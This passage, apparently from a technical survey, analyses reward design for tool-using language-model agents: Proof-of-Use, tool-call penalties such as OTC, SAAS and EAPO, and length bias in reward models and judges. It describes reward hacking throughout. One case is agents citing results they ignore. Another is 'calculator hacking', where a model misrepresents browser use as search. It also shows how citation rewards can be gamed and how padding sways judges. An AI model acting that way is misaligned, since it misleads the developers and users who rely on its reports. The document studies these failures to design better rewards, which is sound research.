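Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to prevent the tool-call hacking described earlier, in which an agent earns a high reward even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They report that such an agent settles into a narrow pattern of calls, and that its reasoning and answer stay the same even when the retrieved text changes meaningfully.

Their main example of the first symptom is DeepResearcher+, a version of an existing research agent that they retrained with a larger set of tools. Its reward covered only the answer and the format. After training, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and 3.2% used the browsing tool that opens pages. They track this kind of collapse with the normalised entropy of the tool mix,

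$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. The entropy is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. For DeepResearcher+, it comes to about 0.22 if the remaining 2.2% of calls went to a third tool.

Low entropy is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignores its evidence, because search results include snippets that may be enough to answer easy questions. High entropy also proves little, since an agent could score 1 by calling each tool in turn without reading the results.

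### Altering the retrieved text

A count of calls, pages or citations can't reveal the second symptom, because it would be the same whether the pages contained the answer or random words. One test for it is to alter the text, as in the earlier example of the Nagold, and keep everything else the same. Any systematic difference in the agent's behaviour must then come from the text.

Proof-of-Use makes a version of this test part of the reward. As described earlier, the agent must state after each tool result whether it was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. For one step per run, the training program takes the probability *q* that the model assigns to calling the result helpful. It then alters the result and measures the new probability *q′*. The reward is

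$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent called the result helpful}\\ q' - q & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the program replaces the cited passages with text on unrelated topics, so a model that reads them should become less confident that they help. If its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. A model that calls everything helpful stays at 0.9 and gets no reward. In the second case, the program replaces one passage with invented text that seems relevant to the query, and the model gets a larger reward if it becomes more inclined to call the result helpful.

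Two other rewards concern the answer. For the answer-support reward, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports the answer. The score is 0 if the agent never called a tool or never made a valid statement about a result. The correctness reward compares the answer with the reference answer. The program mixes them:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\big)$$

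Here $\bar c$ is a running average of the agent's correctness, τ is a threshold, κ controls how sharply the weights change, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. α is high while the agent is mostly wrong, so support counts more at first, and the weight shifts to correctness as the agent improves. The total reward is the average of the citation, evidence and answer rewards, or −1 if the run breaks the formatting rules.

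### Can an agent game these rewards?

The citation reward gives +1 or −1 for each statement about a tool result. Used alone, it is easy to game because it doesn't depend on whether the cited passages are relevant. An agent can earn +1 every time by always outputting "helpful" and citing the first result, or by always outputting "not helpful" and citing nothing.

The other rewards make this less profitable. Suppose training is far enough along that α is close to 0. The formulas then give these totals, taking the evidence reward as 0 when there is no result to alter:

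| Run | Citation | Evidence | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from memory, no search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Right answer from memory after one search, first result always called helpful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Right answer based on the result | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer based on the result | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |

The agent in the second row doubles its reward with a search that has no effect on its answer. Using the search result earns a higher reward, so training should push the agent to use it if it tries both. The agent also has no incentive to make more than one pointless search, because the citation reward is an average over steps and a second search with another valid statement doesn't raise it.

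A more serious gap is that the evidence reward scores the agent's judgement of a result rather than the agent's answer. An agent could correctly judge that a page about Weil der Stadt is helpful, cite it, and still answer from memory, earning the same 0.90 as an agent that used the page. The answer-support reward doesn't rule this out, because a remembered answer can agree with the cited page.

The alterations are also crude. The model can notice that a passage about a town has been replaced with one about cooking just by checking the topic, but it would need to read more closely to notice that the river had changed from the Würm to the Nagold. When the program inserts invented text, it rewards the model for finding a plausible passage helpful even if it is false. That could make the agent more credulous, although the researchers did not test this.

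### Results of Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate runs that GPT-5 had written, then applied GRPO with groups of eight runs. The training questions, which require combining facts from several pages, came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The researchers tested the agent on 3,197 questions from these two datasets and five others. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language-model judge accepted.

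| Dataset | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ (more tools) | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

More tools made DeepResearcher worse on five of the seven datasets. Proof-of-Use had the best judge score of any agent in the study on all seven, but its F1 score was second-best on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle. F1 may be the fairer test, because Proof-of-Use's training rewarded answers that a language-model judge accepted.

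Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered Proof-of-Use's score less than DeepResearcher's. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Proof-of-Use fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

Which part of the method is responsible is less clear. The imitation stage alone did not produce a strong agent, with a judge score of 45.5 on HotpotQA, but it may have given the later training a better start than DeepResearcher+ had. Without the answer-support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed. Altering the evidence at two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result.

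These scores measure correct answers, and an agent can answer correctly without using its evidence. The direct evidence on tool-call hacking is a single example in which Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's entire output with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, while Proof-of-Use called the result unhelpful and decided to try another tool. They say this difference was consistent across questions but give no rates. A stronger test would change one decisive fact in many runs and compare how often each agent's answer changes.

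### The browser as a calculator

An agent can also use a tool's output and still misrepresent what it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The paper classifies this as a form of reward hacking that first appeared with GPT-5.1, but doesn't identify a reward or training step that caused it.

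To predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecast had been.

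The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. This was the biggest forecasting error among 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasters attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, which particularly affect tool use.

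Calculator hacking is rare, but it would be hard to detect with any of the measures above. Each case looks like ordinary browser use in a log and adds one to the count of browser calls. Altering the tool's output might not expose it either, because if the browser returns a sum and the model repeats it, changing the sum would change the answer, and the run would pass a test of whether the model used the result. A checker has to compare what the model sent to the browser with what it implied it was doing. The graders that Williams and colleagues used could also read the model's reasoning, which outside researchers usually cannot see.

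## Penalising tool calls

An outcome reward gives a correct answer 1 whether the agent made two tool calls or twenty, so an extra search is worth making whenever it might help. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with an outcome reward alone, and by step 50 nearly every run contained a search, even on questions the model could answer from memory. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs by two recent Qwen models on GAIA, a test of long tasks that need several tools. They judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

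Penalising tool calls is the obvious remedy, but the slack budgets that Abdelaziz and colleagues used depend on a reference list, which most questions don't have. Without one, the designer needs another way to tell needless calls from useful ones.

### Searches triggered by a label

An outcome reward can also teach an agent to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from a Python interpreter. In each training run they added an irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. One cue, a line resembling a web-index reference, appeared at the start of each factual question. They then tested the agent on maths problems with and without this cue and compared how often it searched the web.

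| Cue on the factual questions in training | Rise in search rate, GSM8K (school maths) | Rise in search rate, DeepMath (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index reference | 39.2 points | 19.9 points |
| "Reference" tag | 20.1 points | 7.7 points |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 9.5 points | 21.7 points |

The search rate on GSM8K was 40.1% with the web-index cue and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so an outcome reward would barely penalise the useless searches.

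Python-like cues on the maths problems had no comparable effect. They raised Python calls on factual questions about as much in agents trained with the cues as in agents trained without them. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has already learned to use. They point to the agent's accuracy during training, which rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Their conclusion fits the results, but the experiment had only one well-learned tool and one poorly learned tool, which differ in many other ways, and a single short training run for each cue.

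The cue also had to suit the tool. Python-like cues on the factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The effect of the answer-tag cue largely disappeared when only 70% of the training questions that carried it were factual.

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each call. The judge saw the question, the tool and the agent's input to the tool, and decided whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each needless call cost 0.5:

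$$R = C - 0.5\,N_{\text{needless}}$$

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In agents trained with this charge, no cue raised the search rate by more than 0.3 points. With the web-index cue present, accuracy on GSM8K was 92.8% instead of 83.0%.

These results cover only maths problems, where an agent that never searches does fine, so they don't show whether the agent still searched on factual questions that required it. The penalty is also large, since a right answer with three needless calls scores −0.5, less than a wrong answer with none. The judge's standard is what a competent model could do, which may be more than a 7-billion-parameter agent can do. If the judge can recall a fact and the agent can't, the agent loses 0.5 for looking it up.

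### A flat charge

Charging the same amount for every call needs no judge. With a charge of *c* and *N* calls, the reward is

$$R = C - cN$$

Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, each search subtracts 0.1, and three searches raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 85%. The average reward is 0.60 without searching and 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 with the three searches. Training therefore teaches the agent to skip the searches, even though they would raise its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

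If a right answer earns a reward of 1, three searches that raise the success rate by 25 percentage points increase the expected reward only when the penalty per call is below 0.25/3, or about 0.083. A penalty of 0.05 is low enough for that, but it would still discourage five searches that raise success from 10% to 30% on a harder question, because they would add 0.20 to the expected reward and 0.25 in penalties. Skipping searches is the right choice if the burden of each call on the user really is a tenth of the value of a right answer. Usually, though, the designer chose the penalty to discourage waste and didn't intend to sacrifice accuracy.

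GRPO can magnify a tiny penalty just as it magnifies a tiny bonus. If every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO most strongly reinforces the run that stopped soonest, and this happens mostly on hard questions. If every answer is right, the runs with the most calls still get negative advantages, which Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call "sign reversal". A penalty is arguably meant to discourage wasteful runs, but GRPO discourages them just as strongly when the waste is trivial. Fang and Sun therefore normalise the accuracy and efficiency rewards separately and cap the efficiency part relative to the accuracy part.

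Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on searches. Searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. A tight limit can do milder damage. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), a model coordinates tools under a cost target. Lowering the target from 8 to 4 reduced accuracy by 3.14 points, while raising it above 8 helped only modestly.

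### Full marks for never calling

The developers of S1-VL, a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images, made a similar mistake with a score that had no explicit charge. The model can write Python code to crop or enlarge part of an image before answering. In *S1-VL* (2026), its developers, ScienceOne AI, report that they first used the reward

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

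The reward terms scored the answer, the consistency of the reasoning, and how sparingly the model used the tool. The model received a perfect tool score if it made zero or one calls, and further calls lowered the score. During training, the model stopped using the tool entirely.

The tool score can't be the whole explanation, because one call scored as well as none. The consistency score seems to have discouraged cropping. If the model cropped the image, that score also depended on whether the crop showed what the answer required, and a run without a crop could not fail this check.

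In the revised reward, a run with the wrong format earns −1. Any other run earns

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where the bonus is 1 if the run used the tool at all, and

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n = 0\\ 1 & n = 1\\ \tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{(n-1)\pi}{7}\right) & 2 \le n \le 8 \end{cases}$$

Together, the last two terms of the reward come to:

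| Calls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from tool use | 0 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.161 | 0.100 |

The model stopped avoiding the tool, but the new formula gives the highest reward for exactly one call on every question. A model that can read a chart without cropping it still gets 0.2 more reward if it crops the chart first, and even eight calls earn more than none. This does little harm on tests where zooming in usually helps. On HRBench-4K, a test of fine detail in large images, accuracy rose from 86.40% to 91.38% over this stage of training. On a mixture of tasks, the same formula would produce needless calls.

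It also matters whether a run with a wrong answer can still receive the 0.2. ScienceOne AI say that a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but their printed formula doesn't include this condition.

### Scaling the reward for a right answer

*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a right answer by a tool score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets 0, however few calls the model makes. When the researchers added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls and answering wrongly.

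In the GRPO version, the score compares a run's *m* calls with *n*, the fewest calls in any right run on that question so far. For right runs, their formulas simplify to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \sin\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n} & n > 0\\[2mm] \cos\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+c} & n = 0 \end{cases}$$

where *c* is the limit on calls, which was 4 in the search experiments. If the fewest is two, right runs with two, three and four calls earn 1, 0.95 and 0.87. If some run got the answer right with no calls, right runs with one, two and four calls earn 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50. A second version uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older training method that doesn't compare runs in groups, and always applies the cosine formula.

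Here are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with Search-R1 as the baseline that doesn't charge for calls:

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Calls | HotpotQA: right | Calls | Bamboogle: right | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, PPO | 44.9% | 3.28 | 38.0% | 3.74 | 37.5% | 3.64 |
| OTC, PPO | 44.6% | 1.04 | 38.3% | 1.46 | 39.1% | 1.83 |
| OTC, GRPO | 44.4% | 0.99 | 36.6% | 1.01 | 25.0% | 0.78 |

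With PPO, the agent made 50% to 68% fewer calls and was about as accurate as before, which is good evidence that most of the baseline's searches were unnecessary. But a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. The GRPO version made the fewest calls, but on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining two facts, it answered 16 of 64 correctly instead of 24. That version changed the training method as well as the reward, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the drop.

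Penalising tool calls can also raise accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) reports that adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4.24 and 5.14 points on two scientific claim-checking tests, while calls per question fell from 1.05 to 0.74. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so the agent without the term may have made calls that distracted it.

Ye and colleagues report a more worrying result from a 27-billion-parameter model they trained with a conventional efficiency reward as a baseline. Partway through training, the model collapsed towards making no tool calls. They warn that the standard in OTC's reward changes with the policy, because it comes from the agent's own runs. When OTC keeps the lowest count found so far, that standard can only become stricter. Once one run gets a question right without calls, *n* stays at 0 for that question.

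### Right answers per call

Wang and colleagues also propose a measure of efficiency called tool productivity:

$$\text{tool productivity} = \frac{\text{number of right answers}}{\text{total number of tool calls}}$$

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, a later version of the paper, reports that this ratio rose by up to 215.4% and the number of tool calls fell by up to 68.3%.

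But the ratio of correct answers to tool calls can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose one agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with 100 calls, and another answers 40 correctly with 20 calls. The first scores 0.6 and the second scores 2.0. An agent that makes one call in total and answers everything else from memory would score higher still if it got at least three questions right.

The ratio also counts answers the agent would have got without the tool. If both agents could answer 35 questions without tools, the first gained 25 answers from 100 calls and the second gained 5 from 20. Both gained 0.25 answers per call, so the second agent's calls were no more productive than the first's.

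This happened in the Bamboogle results above, where the GRPO agent's productivity was 0.32, about three times the baseline's 0.10, even though it gave a third fewer right answers. Reporting accuracy and calls separately, as Wang and colleagues also do, lets readers judge whether the reduction in calls justifies the loss of accuracy.

### Charging for what the agent could do alone

In SAAS, Tang and colleagues estimate whether the agent needs to search before charging it. For each question, the program samples four runs with search disabled and four with search enabled, and sorts the question into one of three classes:

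- No search needed: at least two of the four search-free runs are right.
- Search needed: no search-free run is right, but at least one run with search is.
- Undetermined: anything else.

Only fully correct runs pay. A right run with *N* searches has its reward changed by

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\,N & \text{no search needed}\\ -0.05\,\max(0,\,N-N_{\min}) & \text{search needed}\\ 0 & \text{undetermined}\end{cases}$$

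where $N_{\min}$ is the fewest searches in any right run with search enabled. The charge starts only when accuracy has stopped improving under the outcome reward, so the agent learns to search before it learns to hold back.

Compared with an outcome reward, SAAS cut the 7-billion-parameter agent's searches from 2.94 to 0.97 per question, and its average accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. Two smaller models made roughly half as many searches, and their accuracy fell by less than a percentage point each. Most of the 7-billion-parameter agent's drop in accuracy came on questions that combine several facts, such as those in HotpotQA, where its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. Its accuracy hardly changed on TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough.

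SAAS uses four attempts to estimate whether the agent can answer a question unaided, which gives only a rough estimate. On a yes-or-no question, an agent guessing at random gets at least two of four right 69% of the time. The program would then penalise every search on a question the agent knows nothing about. Luck can also make $N_{\min}$ too low. If one run on the Kepler question looks up his birthplace and happens to remember the river, $N_{\min}$ is 1, and a run that checks both facts is penalised for the second search.

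The estimate can also go out of date. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When the researchers classified the questions only once using the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 42.8% instead of 45.8%. Penalising tool calls from the start of training gave an even lower accuracy of 40.9%.

### Charging mainly on easy questions

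Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make the charge depend on how often the agent fails. Their method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), samples 16 runs per question and disables tools in at least two of them. The difficulty *d* is the share of the 16 that are wrong. A run with *m* calls has its original reward multiplied by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(m-m_{\min})}$$

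where $m_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any right run. Suppose a right run makes two more calls than the minimum. If 14 of the 16 runs failed, it keeps 89% of its reward. If only two failed, it keeps 24%. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) similarly gives efficiency more weight on questions where more of the group's answers are right.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EAPO averaged an F1 score of 51.6 on four sets of factual questions, compared with 46.8 for ordinary GRPO, and made 2.08 tool calls per question instead of 2.87. The penalty on tool calls seems to be responsible for the reduction, since removing it raised calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49. Removing it also lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. EAPO also gives some words more weight than others in the update, and removing that weighting lowered F1 by a similar amount, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole gain in accuracy.

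EAPO did not reduce tool use on maths, where the average number of calls went from 0.96 to 0.99. The untrained model gets 90.2% of GSM8K questions right without tools, yet the EAPO agent still made about one call per question, even though the penalty should be strongest on easy questions like these. This is possibly because the tool-free runs come from a prompt that forbids tools, so reinforcing them may not teach the agent to skip tools when the prompt allows them. Fang and Sun penalise tool calls in correct runs on any question with a failure rate below 80%. Their agent's average number of calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02, while its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AMC23, a harder maths competition, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

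A low failure rate doesn't show that tools are unnecessary, because a question may be easy only with tools. Suppose runs with tools succeed 95% of the time and runs without tools always fail. If 14 runs use tools and two don't, the failure rate *d* is about 0.17. EAPO doesn't penalise the minimum number of calls, but a correct run that makes one extra call to check its answer keeps only 47% of its reward.

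### Setting a budget before training

CARE-PO takes the standard from outside the policy. Before training, a judge model reduces a successful run on each task to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the task's budget *B*. In simplified form, a right run earns

$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{N}{B} + \text{share of required evidence missed}$$

where γ sets how steeply the reward falls. A right answer without any calls misses all the evidence, so *u* is 1 and it earns the same as a run that spends its whole budget and finds everything. The full version charges double for repeated calls and gives wrong runs partial credit for evidence.

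Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with a sparing and a thorough setting that the user selects in the prompt. None of the models stopped calling tools. On GAIA, five of the six combinations of size and setting had a higher success rate than the untrained model and made fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both settings.

These designs differ on the question from the flat-charge example, where three calls raise success from 60% to 85%. The table gives average rewards before GRPO's normalisation, assuming that half of EAPO's runs make no calls, that SAAS classifies the question as needing no search, and that CARE-PO has the correct budget of three calls.

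| Reward | No calls | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Flat charge of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| OTC | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SAAS | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| EAPO | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| CARE-PO | 0.60 | at least 0.85 |

OTC and EAPO favour skipping the calls, even though neither rewards a wrong answer. A single right answer without calls sets their minimum to zero, so they penalise all three calls. SAAS misjudges the question in the same way, but its penalty is small enough that the calls remain worthwhile. CARE-PO does best here because its budget doesn't depend on lucky runs. Ye and colleagues argue that an error in the budget changes the strength of the pressure but not its direction. However, the strength can still determine what the agent does. If the judge had set the budget at one call, the three calls would yield a reward of about 0.44 with γ = 1, ignoring partial credit, and the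 agent would do better to guess.

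## Response length as a score

A budget for tool calls limits only part of what an agent does, because the agent also writes text. Developers measure this text in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A length score can mean very different things depending on whether it counts the agent's reasoning or its answer. The reasoning comes first, and the user may never look at it. The user does read the answer, which is often all that a judge sees. On the Kepler question, one agent might reason for 2,000 tokens and answer "Würm", while another guesses immediately and then writes 2,000 tokens about the river.

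*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained a reasoning model. The reward for helpfulness depended only on the final summary, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the model's reasoning.

A designer can add a bonus or penalty for length to the score. Length can also affect the score unintentionally, because the people or models comparing answers may prefer longer ones.

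### Length in preference training

To train a chatbot on preferences, developers collect pairs of answers, with a label in each pair for the better one. They train a reward model to predict the labels and then use its score as the reward. If the labels favour longer answers, the reward model can learn to score answers by their length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much response length matters, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They used three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD). Training with PPO and a KL penalty made answers longer on all three. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

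They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% remained.

Next, they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

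The target length *L* was 156 tokens on WebGPT, so any 78-token answer earned 0.5. Language models simulating human annotators then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before training. The table gives win rates, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
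| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Measured from 50%, which is an even match, the length-only reward reproduced six of the eight percentage points gained on WebGPT and the whole gain on the other two datasets.

A judge's bias toward long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers sampled from the model before length training was longer than the length-trained model's answer but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. The length reward may therefore have improved the answers somewhat. Even so, it is a bad sign for the learned reward models that they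 did hardly any better with far more information.

Removing the preference for length was difficult. Penalizing long answers made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer to 72 tokens, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to reward-model training worked better, giving a correlation of 0.35 and an accuracy of 62.5%. DeepSeek-AI later built its helpfulness data so that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall.

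### Length-controlled evaluation

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test of chatbots, had the same problem. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers, and the model's score is its win rate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised its score to 64.3% by asking it for as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9% by asking it to be concise.

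Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(m + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + d\right)$$

Here *m* reflects the quality of the model, *d* the difficulty of the instruction, Δℓ the difference in length and *s* the standard deviation of that difference. With the tanh function, the effect of length levels off for large differences. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if *m* + *d* is −0.4 and the length term is +0.8, the predicted win rate is 60% with the length term and 40% without it.

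With this adjustment, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the drop in sensitivity to prompts is large.

The adjustment can also remove too much. If a longer answer wins because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length. Developers can also exploit the adjustment by having a model cut its answers short on instructions it handles badly, so that its failures seem to result from brevity. Dubois and colleagues limit this by shrinking the length coefficient towards zero. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

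### Do current judges prefer long answers?

Papers from 2026 still list a preference for length among the known biases of language-model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained against such a judge may learn to exploit the bias instead of improving. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure of it:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the longer answer is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}$$

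A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 30 points. A judge that always picks the longer answer has a bias of 100 points.

The newest direct test suggests that the bias has changed direction, at least for empty padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of correct answers, one of them clearer and more coherent than the other. A language model then padded one answer with redundant sentences. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, minus the changes that occur when a judge gets the same prompt twice.

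| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted towards the padded answer in both positions. The five judges from 2026 shifted away from it, so padding made little difference to an answer that would have lost anyway, but it often stopped the better answer from winning. All the judges were prompted to ignore length. Some of the changed verdicts may still be reasonable, because padding can make a clear answer less clear.

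The padding added no information, so this doesn't show that current judges are immune to length. An agent can also lengthen an answer with plausible details. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that judges of answers about images were often swayed by how informative an answer seemed. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly more often than chance when it was the wrong choice in half of them. An agent trained against judges like these might stop repeating itself and still learn to add unnecessary or false details.

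### Why DeepSeek's reasoning grew longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through GRPO with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer even though the reward had no length term.

One explanation is that longer reasoning helped. If the model is right more often when it checks its work, a reward for right answers reinforces the checking and the extra text that comes with it. DeepSeek-AI takes this view, citing the model's growing tendency to reflect on its work and try other approaches.

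At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, points out that a limit set too low cuts off valid reasoning, which then receives no reward. In effect, this penalises long reasoning. The survey describes one project, DeepScaleR, that raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, with better performance each time.

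Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that part of the growth may come from the arithmetic of GRPO. The method divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose a group contains two right and two wrong answers, so that the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
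| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training pushes down the probability of each token in the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as that of each token in the long one. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less, and wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the same division by length favours short ones.

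Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, it made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing reasoning performance. Responses still grew with the reward, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. Because the experiments used much smaller models than DeepSeek's, they can't show how much the bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's responses.

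*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some independent support. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong responses than when it learned from right ones alone. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is usually small, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that treats each response as a unit. Developers can also avoid the problem by giving every token in the batch the same weight, as the DAPO method does, according to *λ-GRPO* (2025).

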